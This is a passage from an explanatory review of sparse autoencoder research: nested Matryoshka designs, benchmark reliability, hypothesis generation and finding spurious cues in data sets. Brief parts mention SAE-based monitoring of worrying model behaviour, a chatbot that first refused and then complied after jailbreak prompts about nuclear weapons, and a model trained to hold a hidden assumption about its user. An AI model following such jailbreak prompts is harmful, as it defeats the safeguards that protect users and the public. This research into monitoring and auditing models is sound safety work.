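The other 70% could still be meaningful. If a model had 10,000 equally common concepts and each SAE had room for a random 3,000 of them, two SAEs would share about 30% of their latents even if every latent was correct. But real concepts are not equally common, and SAEs tend to learn the frequent ones first, so limited room probably explains only part of the disagreement. Either way, the latents from a single training run are not a definitive list of the model's concepts.

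### Nested dictionaries

The technical reply to all this is that some of these faults come from the training objective, so a better objective can remove them. The main example is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It is a single SAE whose first latents also have to work as smaller SAEs on their own. Apart from a term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, its loss is

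$$L=\sum_{m\in M}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. In the main experiment $M$ contained five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536.

In the example of "short", suppose the general latent is in the small dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in the larger one. The small dictionary then has to rebuild (1, 1) without the second latent. The squared error is 1 if the general latent fires, because that leaves an error of (0, 1), and 2 if it doesn't. Failing to fire now adds 1 to the loss, far more than absorption saves at the penalty weight of 0.1 used in the earlier San Francisco example.

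The early latents therefore tend to become general and the later ones specific. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and a general one for female words that also fired on "Lily".

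On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured these differences from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, as expected, because absorption had reduced the number of latents that needed to be active. Scores for automated interpretation were about the same. On almost all measures, the Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while the other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that these faults are not fundamental limits of SAEs. Even Smith and colleagues called the design an optimistic sign.

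There is strong evidence that the nested design reduces absorption, but it works only if the general latent belongs to an earlier group than the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every nested dictionary contains both, and training rewards absorption as before. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents recur across training runs (seed dependence) or levels of sparsity.

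### Whether new designs help in practice

A lower absorption rate shows that Matryoshka SAEs fix the fault they were built to fix, but it doesn't show that they are more useful. Researchers had mostly judged new designs by how well they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to test whether progress by that standard carried over to other things people want from an SAE. They used its eight measures to evaluate more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

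SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the more practical measures. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but came first on five of the eight measures at typical sparsities, and their lead grew with width. The five were absorption, probing with a few latents, and three tests of whether an SAE keeps concepts separate. One of these tests, RAVEL, checks whether editing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. These comparisons are between SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines without SAEs do better on several of the tasks.

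Kantamneni and colleagues used their 113 probing tasks to test whether newer designs work better in practice. They compared eight designs on Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, and scored each by its best average AUC across several levels of sparsity. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the scatter was considerably larger than the improvement.

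The dictionaries tested had only 16,000 latents, and the Matryoshka design shows its advantage more clearly at 65,000. Eight designs are also too few to detect a small trend. The result is compatible with some progress, but an improvement large enough to make SAEs good probes would have been visible after a year of new designs.

In April 2026, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues tried to reduce absorption further in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on text after replacing a random 30% of its tokens with an ellipsis. This breaks up words that usually occur together, so a specific latent is less likely to absorb a general one. On Gemma-2-2B, the absorption score, where 100 means no absorption, rose from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active latents but fell slightly with 80.

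They also ran the eight out-of-distribution probing tasks from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Masking improved the average AUC by 2.4% on Gemma and 1.5% on a smaller model, but probes on the raw activations still performed better. This is consistent with absorption causing some of the poor generalisation and other faults causing the rest.

### Whether the benchmarks can tell

Small gains like these matter only if the measures are reliable. In May 2026, David Chanin, who had led the work on absorption, audited six of the measures now in SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He repeated each measure on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of them with the correct answers on artificial data.

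Two measures, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR tests how much bias disappears from a classifier trained on biased data when researchers switch off the relevant latents. TPP tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and leaves the others alone. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAEs were trained, as if training made them worse. On the artificial data, SCR at its standard setting gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP barely correlated with how close a dictionary was to the true directions.

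Probing with a few latents was more reliable. On concepts the SAEs had room to learn, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 to 0.9 with the quality of the directions. The most reliable measure was a version that uses the 113 data sets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Critics had used these data sets to show the weakness of SAEs, but they are also useful for improving them.

Even good measures often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and found that only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from chance. Four of those seven only measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three runs. A researcher who trains each variant once may therefore choose one that scored best by chance.

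SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs ranked first, so that part of the case for them is now weak. The evidence that they reduce absorption is stronger. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, but a fall from 0.49 to 0.05 is unlikely to be noise. The gains from masking are only a few points and would be more convincing if several training runs reproduced them.

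### Treating SAEs as clustering

The other reply does not depend on better designs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the negative results, wrote in response to Marks that SAEs are a "pretty neat unsupervised technique" for making partial sense of activations. He thought they were more like clustering algorithms than a method for discovering the model's "true representational directions", and Marks agreed.

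Clustering sorts data into groups without labels. A shop might sort its customers into five groups or fifty, and a second run of the same program might draw the boundaries differently. The lack of a correct number of groups doesn't mean that clustering has failed. If SAEs are similar, splitting, compound latents and disagreement between training runs are normal, and choosing a size that suits the task, as Leask and colleagues advise, is what people who use clustering already do.

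I think this is a good answer to the complaint that SAEs find no canonical set of latents, provided that nobody using them needs one. A researcher can still use a latent for Einstein to see that a model is responding to Einstein, even if another SAE would have represented the same activation as a German scientist.

The clustering view is a weaker answer to absorption. A cluster of S-words without "short" is a legitimate cluster, but the label "starts with S" is then wrong, and someone who relies on it will draw false conclusions when the latent does not activate. Matryoshka SAEs are therefore useful even to people who accept the clustering view. They also provide broad and narrow clusters in one dictionary, so researchers have less need to train SAEs of several sizes.

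Under the clustering view, SAEs are no longer expected to decompose a model completely into its true concepts, so the plan for enumerative safety is dropped too. Their latents are also no longer expected to be crisp, since a cluster can be informative without containing every case that its label suggests. The third original hope, finding unknown unknowns, remains. Rajamanoharan thought SAEs could still help people form hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but he wasn't sure they did this better than methods that work without access to the model's activations or without compute-intensive training beforehand.

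## Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Rajamanoharan also thought that once someone has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably give better results than an SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, built a general defence of SAEs on the same division of labour. It goes roughly as follows:

1. In the tasks where SAEs lost, someone had chosen the concept beforehand, such as happy tweets to detect or the Golden Gate Bridge to talk about.
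2. In the tasks where SAEs did well, the concepts were the result. Researchers asked, for example, which concepts predict clicks on a headline.
3. Nobody can collect labelled examples of a concept that nobody has named, so nobody can train a probe for it.
4. The losses on known concepts are therefore no evidence against using SAEs to discover unknown ones.

A concept is "unknown" here if it comes out of the task and nobody specified it at the start. The finding that Republicans in Congress talk more about illegal immigration therefore counts as a discovery, even though it is unsurprising.

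Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery, because researchers can check a discovered concept without the SAE. Suppose a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks. They can have a person or a language model mark which headlines mention protests, then compare the click rates. The comparison would still be correct if the latent had missed half of the protest headlines, but a protest detector built on that latent would miss half of them.

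The check can identify wrong suggestions but not missing ones. A concept is never suggested if the dictionary has no latent for it, or if its latent fails to activate so often that the link with clicks disappears. The missing London boroughs and the absorbed S-words therefore still matter for discovery, and the last step of the argument is too strong.

The positive evidence was also limited in June 2025. Peng and colleagues relied mainly on two studies. One was Anthropic's work on how a model plans rhymes and adds numbers. Peng and the same four colleagues had written the other.

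### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

The other study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding concepts in a collection of texts that predict some outcome. The method uses an SAE to split up text embeddings, not to explain a language model's behaviour. Each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model that summarises a whole text. The SAE needs only about a thousand latents because it covers one collection of texts rather than all of language.

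A regression then picks the latents that best predict the outcome, using an L1 penalty that researchers adjust to keep exactly 20. For each one, GPT-4o reads texts that activate it strongly or weakly and proposes three descriptions. The method keeps the description that best matches the latent, which gives a hypothesis such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

A latent may predict clicks while its description does not, because the two never match perfectly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Let $Y$ be the outcome, scaled from 0 to 1, let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active, and let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text contains the described concept. The separation score $S(Z)$ is the difference in average outcome between texts with $Z=1$ and texts with $Z=0$. Then

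$$S(\hat Z)\;\ge\;S(Z)-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z=0],\Pr[\hat Z=0])}$$

where precision and recall measure how well the description and the latent agree. Suppose a latent is active on 10% of headlines and has a separation of 0.15. If precision and recall are both 0.95, the description has a separation of at least 0.15 − 0.05/0.9, or about 0.09. If they are both 0.8, the limit falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Latents are often less accurate than that, so the hypotheses need testing on new data.

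For this test, GPT-4o-mini marked which of the 20 concepts appeared in each held-out text, and the researchers counted how many concepts were significant predictors of the outcome in a regression that included all 20. The texts were pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown readers one of each pair at random, Yelp restaurant reviews, and speeches in Congress from 2005 to 2007. The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics, HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses, and NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units.

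| Method | Headlines: significant (AUC) | Yelp: significant (R²) | Congress: significant (AUC) | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

The SAE's main advantage is the number of hypotheses it finds, which helps a researcher who wants many ideas to choose from. Its lead in prediction is smaller. On the speeches, HypoGeniC came within 0.02 of the SAE's AUC with a third as many significant hypotheses. On Yelp ratings, HypoGeniC predicted slightly better, but its best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the meal overall, nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

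NLParam also shows that the premise about probes doesn't apply to all supervised methods. It was supervised, because it learned from the clicks, ratings and party labels, but nobody had labelled the concepts it found, and it named its units afterwards. An ordinary probe needs labels for a concept, but other methods can discover the concept without them.

Some of the findings went beyond earlier research on the same data. Economists had published 300 short phrases that distinguish the parties' speeches, and counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. For example, the economists' list links the phrase "oil companies" with Democrats, while the corresponding hypothesis is that Democrats criticise oil companies.

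Movva and colleagues also tested HypotheSAEs where they knew the right answers. They marked the Wikipedia articles on five topics as positive and checked whether each of four methods could identify the topics. HypotheSAEs found two exactly and came close on the rest, suggesting historical battles, for instance, when the topic was battles since 1800. With 15 topics, the average F1 score between its hypotheses and the true topics was 0.47. That was the best of the four methods, but discovery was still far from complete even in a simple case.

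The method was also cheap and fast. Analysing the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. HypoGeniC cost $11 and took almost ten hours, and NLParam cost $70 and took 15 hours, even though those two used fewer than a fifth of the speeches. BERTopic was cheaper than all three, at 19 cents.

Others have since built on this approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the regression step so that researchers can control for factors they already know about. For example, a concept may seem to reduce clicks only because it is common in political headlines. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE hypotheses with statistical tests of many concepts at once, and notes that SAEs could have an advantage in discovery even if most criticisms of them are correct.

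### Comparing and sorting large collections of text

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues used an SAE trained on Llama 3.3 70B as a general tool for analyzing text. They ran each document through Llama and recorded each latent's highest value in the document, which in effect labels it with tens of thousands of concepts. The documents can come from any source, including other AI models.

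To compare two collections, they looked for the latents whose frequency differed most. They found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left the "basket", Grok-4 replied that the riddle had not mentioned a basket. A language model that compared the answers directly found smaller differences on average and cost two to eight times as much.

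They also searched for concepts that unexpectedly occur together. As a test, they hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the hidden patterns. A language model that read the whole collection found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

Using the same method, the researchers found that answers to maths problems in the data used to train the model Tulu-3 often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then showed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, even on some coding questions. The language model they used for comparison had missed this pattern.

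This kind of analysis can find only what the dictionary contains. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for 61,521 of the SAE's 65,536 latents, and they suggest that some of the rest were missing because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, had removed many harmful latents. Someone using this SAE to look for harmful behaviour might find nothing because the relevant latents are gone. Jiang and colleagues also warn that absorption affects their methods.

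### Asking a language model instead

The main alternative to SAEs for discovery is a language model that reads the texts and lists what it notices. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compared an improved version of this method with the SAE method of Jiang and colleagues. Nanda co-authored both studies.

Kempf and colleagues objected to judging hypotheses by the difference in frequency alone, because it mixes how often a behaviour occurs with how reliably it tells two models apart. A behaviour that appears in 10% of comparisons and always identifies the right model has a difference of ten percentage points. So does one that appears in every comparison but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, since 55 − 45 is 10. The team therefore measured frequency and accuracy separately on new data, and had language models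 rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

They compared three pairs of models, using answers to 1,000 real user prompts. The two methods scored about the same on accuracy, on how often their hypotheses applied, and on how interesting those hypotheses were. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. For example, when a new version of Gemini used more tables, the language model described it as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model reported that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method was better at detecting small details of wording and format.

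In the hardest test, neither method found that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was female. The assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers to these prompts. The SAE was applied to a separate model's activations as that model processed the answers, so it gave no more access to Gemma's internal state than the language model it was compared with. Kempf and colleagues thought that someone with access to Gemma's activations could plausibly have found the assumption.

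This comparison weakens the claim that SAEs have a special advantage in discovery, at least when the evidence is in the text. SAEs may still cost less to run, since Kempf and colleagues measured only the quality of the findings. An SAE processes each document once and can reuse the result in later comparisons, while a language model has to reread the documents each time.

### Latents for longer passages

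SAEs may have produced such narrow hypotheses partly because they usually work on one token at a time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that this gives people who study conversations with a model too many active latents to read, and that many are "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words. With 128 active latents per token, a 1,000-token answer produces 128,000 activations.

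In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations over each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages. A whole answer then has about 128 active latents. Averaging also removes much of the detail that changes from token to token. For example, if three tokens have the activations (1, 3), (1, −2) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0). The first number, which might represent the tone of the whole answer, stays the same, while the second averages to zero.

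The researchers ran existing conversations with other chatbots through a Qwen model and recorded Qwen's activations. In one example, chosen to illustrate the contrast, a chatbot had wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a latent for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle. The researchers also ran tests on 2,000 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which list of latents described a turn more completely, and preferred the turn-averaged list to the better of two ordinary ones 79.7% of the time. The ordinary SAE was better for identifying a particular turn among ten (95.0% correct against 73.9%) because its latents pick up distinctive words.

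The judge compared each list of latents with Claude's detailed summary of the turn. A language model could therefore already describe the turn well, and these tests show only that one kind of SAE comes closer to that description than another. The SAE adds a link between the description and the activations Qwen produced while processing the turn.

Der and colleagues used that link to study a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot first refused a request, then complied, and finally repeated itself endlessly. In Qwen's activations, they traced a latent for repetitive text back to latents for jailbreak prompts and nuclear weapons in earlier turns. The ordinary SAE had no latent for jailbreak prompts, and tracing back through it led to chemical names and the data format JSON. They assembled this single case partly by hand, and it shows how Qwen processed the conversation, not why the original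 chatbot broke down. In a test on 300 conversations, the estimated links matched the effects of actual interventions less closely for turn-averaged latents than for ordinary ones.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) applied the idea to chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. One design reconstructs a chunk's average activation. Another predicts the average activation of the neighbouring chunk, which should favour the subject of a passage over its exact wording. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from the first design, 34.8% represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE.

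The researchers also looked for latents that detect backtracking, when a writer gives up one plan and tries another. An ordinary latent may just respond to the word "wait", which also appears in "Please wait by the entrance". After the researchers removed such cue words from passages with real backtracking, the best ordinary latents detected under 5% of the passages and the chunk-level latent detected 66%. The design that predicts neighbours did better than the best token-level SAE in a search for passages from the same document with few words in common. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the SAE.

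### Cases that do not fit the distinction

The chunk-level SAEs also did better than token-level ones at steering and at sorting scientific papers by subject, two tasks where the concepts are known in advance. Ordinary SAEs may therefore do poorly on known concepts partly for the same reason that the concepts they discover are narrow. But Wang and colleagues mostly compared SAEs with each other, so these gains don't refute the earlier findings that probes and prompting outperformed SAEs.

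Jiang and colleagues used an SAE successfully on known concepts when they searched for texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned one that contained a loop. Across six collections, the SAE generally matched or beat the other search methods. By Peng's distinction, the SAE should have lost, because the user names the concept at the start. Unlike in the probing contests, however, nobody had labelled examples to train a probe on. The researchers also used a language model's judgement as the correct answer, so having that model read every text would have scored perfectly but cost much more.

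In the 2026 version of their paper, Peng and colleagues cite other successes of this kind: SAeUron, which uses SAEs to make image generators forget chosen concepts, and the steering results of Arad and colleagues. These cases suggest that the distinction between known and unknown concepts depends on how good the alternatives to SAEs are. When people can name a concept, they can also prompt for it, label examples of it or fine-tune a model on it, so an SAE has strong alternatives. It can still be the better choice if those alternatives are weak or expensive. Discovery has fewer established alternatives, but Kempf and colleagues found that a language model can be one.

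Many projects involve both discovery and action. Anthropic finds latents in transcripts of worrying behaviour and can then use them as probes to monitor other transcripts. Once someone has found and named the concept, it is known, so the negative results apply to the monitoring. A team could follow Rajamanoharan's advice by using the latent to collect examples and then training an ordinary probe on them. But if absorption stops the latent from activating on some kinds of case, the examples will lack those cases unless the team finds them another way.

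Peng and colleagues softened their claim between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their paper. They dropped "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the end of the title, which became *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They also removed "cleanly" from the abstract's statement that the distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones. But they slightly strengthened their claim about discovery, changing "powerful tools" to "especially powerful tools".

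### Why discovery alone is a weaker claim

Nanda had largely accepted this division before Peng and colleagues published it. In his exchange with Marks, he wrote that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. He leaned towards making this the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides. He still considered discovery alone a weaker claim than the original three hopes together.

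The difference matters most for safety. Finding one dangerous tendency in a model is useful even if the SAE missed ten others, but showing that a model has no dangerous tendencies requires evidence that the search missed nothing, and none of the discovery studies comes close to providing it.

Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He saw more value in using it when people already know what they are worried about but have no data that separates it from everything else the model is doing.

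## Finding spurious correlations and mislabelled examples

Flawed training data can cause problems that nobody anticipates. Peng and colleagues list spurious correlations, such as a full stop that happens to mark every harmful request, among the unknowns that SAEs could uncover. They note that researchers have repeatedly found accurate medical models relying on illegitimate cues. DeepMind's team and Kantamneni and colleagues both used SAEs to find faults of this kind during the same probing experiments in which SAEs did worse than other methods.

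### Ranking latents by class

The researcher runs every text through the model and the SAE, then ranks each latent $i$ by how much its average value differs between the two classes:

$$d_i=\left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{positive texts}} f_i-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{negative texts}} f_i\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. The next step is to read the descriptions of the highest-ranked latents, and some of the texts that activate them, and look for latents that are unrelated to the task. In a hypothetical data set of harmful and harmless requests, a latent for violence might have an average activation of 2.0 on the harmful requests and 0.3 on the harmless ones, while a latent for question marks might average 0 on the harmful requests and 1.2 on the harmless ones. Both would rank highly, but only the violence latent is relevant to whether a request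 is harmful.

The SAE learns its latents without labels, and nobody has to suspect the fault in advance or collect examples of it. But the ranking needs the data set's own labels, because it compares classes. Random errors in those labels do little damage, though systematic errors can change the order. If a quarter of the labels in each of two equally large classes are flipped at random, every expected difference halves and the order stays the same.

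Jiang and colleagues searched Tulu-3's training data for latents that occurred together unusually often, a method that needs no class labels, and found the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that had written the answers, so it was not there by accident, though it is unclear whether anyone wanted Tulu-3 to learn it. In a collection of internet comments, the same kind of search linked latents for offensive language with latents for race, gender and religion.

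### Question marks, full stops and text length

For their harmful-intent probes, Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A probe trained on these data could have learned to classify questions as harmless. The datasets also had other formatting differences, such as texts that ended in brackets, which the team removed before training the probes it reported on. The team doubted that it would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless someone had read through the data.

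Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a data set for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A single latent had an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Their probes read only the last token, which is where the texts differed.

The automatic description of that latent was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", which doesn't mention punctuation. It might have told a reader that something was wrong, but not what. The fault became clear only from the texts on which the latent was active. Several other tasks in the same study also had a best latent with a suspicious description:

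| Task | Description of the best latent | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation | 0.78 |
| Texts about how long events last | Questions about cost or quantity | 0.88 |
| Texts about causes | Questions, particularly those beginning with "Why?" | 0.95 |
| Short texts | Mathematical or programming notation | 1.00 |
| News topics (three tasks) | The same latent as for short texts | 0.99 |

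Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the latent in the last two rows was tracking the length of the text. Length is the right cue for the task about short texts, but it is a spurious cue for the topic of a news story. The latent for "Why?" is harder to judge, since people do ask about causes by asking why. The ranking can't settle such cases, so someone has to decide whether the cue will still hold where the classifier will be used.

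### Doubtful labels in a grammar data set

CoLA is an established collection of English sentences, each labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one latent in a million-latent SAE seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Its AUC on CoLA was only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were sentences like "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B each judged 1,000 random sentences from CoLA to give an estimate of how many labels were wrong. Their majority verdict contradicted 25% of the sentences' labels. In 2019 Warstadt and others had checked CoLA's labels against the combined judgements of native speakers and found 13% disagreement.

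The figure of 25% is probably too high. The latent and at least two of the three language models marked "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical, but the construction is normal, if slightly literary, and CoLA was right to accept it. The language models may therefore have rejected other unusual but correct sentences. If the latent tends to fire on the same sentences, treating the models' labels as the truth makes the latent look more accurate than it is.

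The researchers also trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression on the raw activations, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier that used only the grammar latent. On new sentences, all three agreed with the language models' verdicts about as often as CoLA's own labels did. On the sentences where those verdicts contradicted CoLA, the single-latent classifier was the most accurate, followed by the 128-latent probe, with logistic regression well behind.

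This is less of a victory than it seems. Let $T$ be the share of all sentences on which a classifier contradicts a wrong label, and $F$ the share on which it contradicts a right one. If 25% of the labels are wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy}=0.75+T-F$$

The labels have an accuracy of 0.75. A classifier with the same accuracy must have $T$ equal to $F$, so half of its disagreements with the labels are false alarms. Suppose that $T$ and $F$ are both 7.5% for logistic regression and both 15% for the latent. The latent then catches 60% of the errors and logistic regression only 30%, but someone checking the latent's disagreements has to read twice as many sentences, and half of them are still false alarms.

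The latent can still help find more of the errors. Logistic regression can use thousands of weights to fit wrong labels, while the grammar latent was learned without any labels and its classifier had only one weight to adjust. But the three language models that supplied the verdicts could have checked the whole data set directly. An SAE would have to cost less than running those models, or catch errors that they miss.

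### What people reward in chatbot answers

Companies train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find out which qualities people favour in these comparisons. For each data set, they trained a small SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. Each SAE had 32 latents, with about four active per pair. A language model described each latent from five pairs, and they dropped the descriptions that did not match their latents on other pairs.

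Up to this point the method uses no preference labels. It shows how the two answers tend to differ, and therefore which preferences the data could reveal at all. The labels come in only when a regression estimates whether people liked each difference:

$$\Pr(A\text{ is preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Including $\ell$ keeps a general preference for long answers from appearing as a preference for their content.

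On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbot answers, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answer was often unsafe. In another data set, Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the people giving feedback placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Researchers who read the examples found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on these votes might learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about it.

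Movva and colleagues also used the latents to choose which pairs to correct. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal latent was strongest and trained a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not drop significantly.

An earlier method, which prompts a language model to explain the preferences, found fewer than two thirds as many statistically significant preferences as the SAE and missed the unsafe votes on LMArena. But Movva and colleagues acknowledge that another group, which prompted language models and clustered their output, had also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety. Other researchers had already reported that training on LMArena data made models less safe. The SAE's contribution was to connect this known problem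 to particular votes and to produce less familiar findings, such as the one about sustainability.

### The same faults without an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues undercut their own positive results by showing that logistic regression could reveal the same faults. For CoLA, they listed the sentences labelled grammatical that the ordinary probe most confidently rated ungrammatical. These included "In front of them happen." and "Susan hopes herself to sleep." The two methods led to the same conclusion about CoLA, but only one sentence was in both the probe's top five and the latent's, so someone cleaning the data might want both lists.

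For the AI-written texts, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and averaged its score for each distinct token. Apart from the letter Q and the marker that begins each text, the highest-scoring tokens were nearly all punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. This method works for any linear probe and doesn't need an SAE.

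However, they ran this check after the SAE had pointed them to punctuation. It shows that the information was available from the probe, but not that a researcher starting from scratch would have thought to look for it or understood the Q's significance. Smith and colleagues speculated that the same method would have exposed the faults in their data, but did not try it.

Language models offer another way to search. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that shows a language model batches of training texts without their labels and prompts it to list surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, the model also writes a short code expression that evaluates to true or false on any text. An expression for "ends in a full stop" can be checked exactly on the whole data set, which avoids the problem of vague or mistaken descriptions of latents. But the method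 only finds patterns that the language model detects, and an expression for "is ungrammatical" would be hard to write.

### Whether SAEs keep an advantage

One answer to the rebuttal is that SAEs were quicker. Subhash and Josh said that finding the faults was "considerably easier" with SAEs, because Neuronpedia, a public website, already had descriptions of the latents and examples of texts that activate them. This depends on someone having paid to train and describe the SAE, but one SAE can serve many projects. Smith and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to belong to the model that will use the data, since the aim is to study the texts. Subhash and Josh's experience is believable but isn't a measurement. They suggested a benchmark in which people do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, which would test the claim properly.

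Another answer is that a probe adds all its cues into a single score. Suppose a probe for AI writing gives 3 points for a full stop and 1 for a stock phrase. Full stops will fill the top of its list and the phrase may go unnoticed, whereas an SAE can have a separate latent for each. Kantamneni and colleagues accept this as a theoretical advantage. Subhash and Josh expected their probe method to fail where the spurious cue was only the second or third most relevant, but did not test this. A researcher might still find the weaker cue by correcting the strongest fault, training a new probe and looking again.

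Some data sets would need many such rounds. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied detectors for AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers. Every detector they trained was almost perfect, which made them suspect that the data were giving the answer away. They trained SAEs on the activations of one detector, discarded latents whose descriptions did not predict their activity well, and looked at which of the rest influenced the detector most. These are four of them:

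| What the latent responds to | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square brackets in lists | 7 | 22,541 |
| "See" used to refer the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |
| A closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

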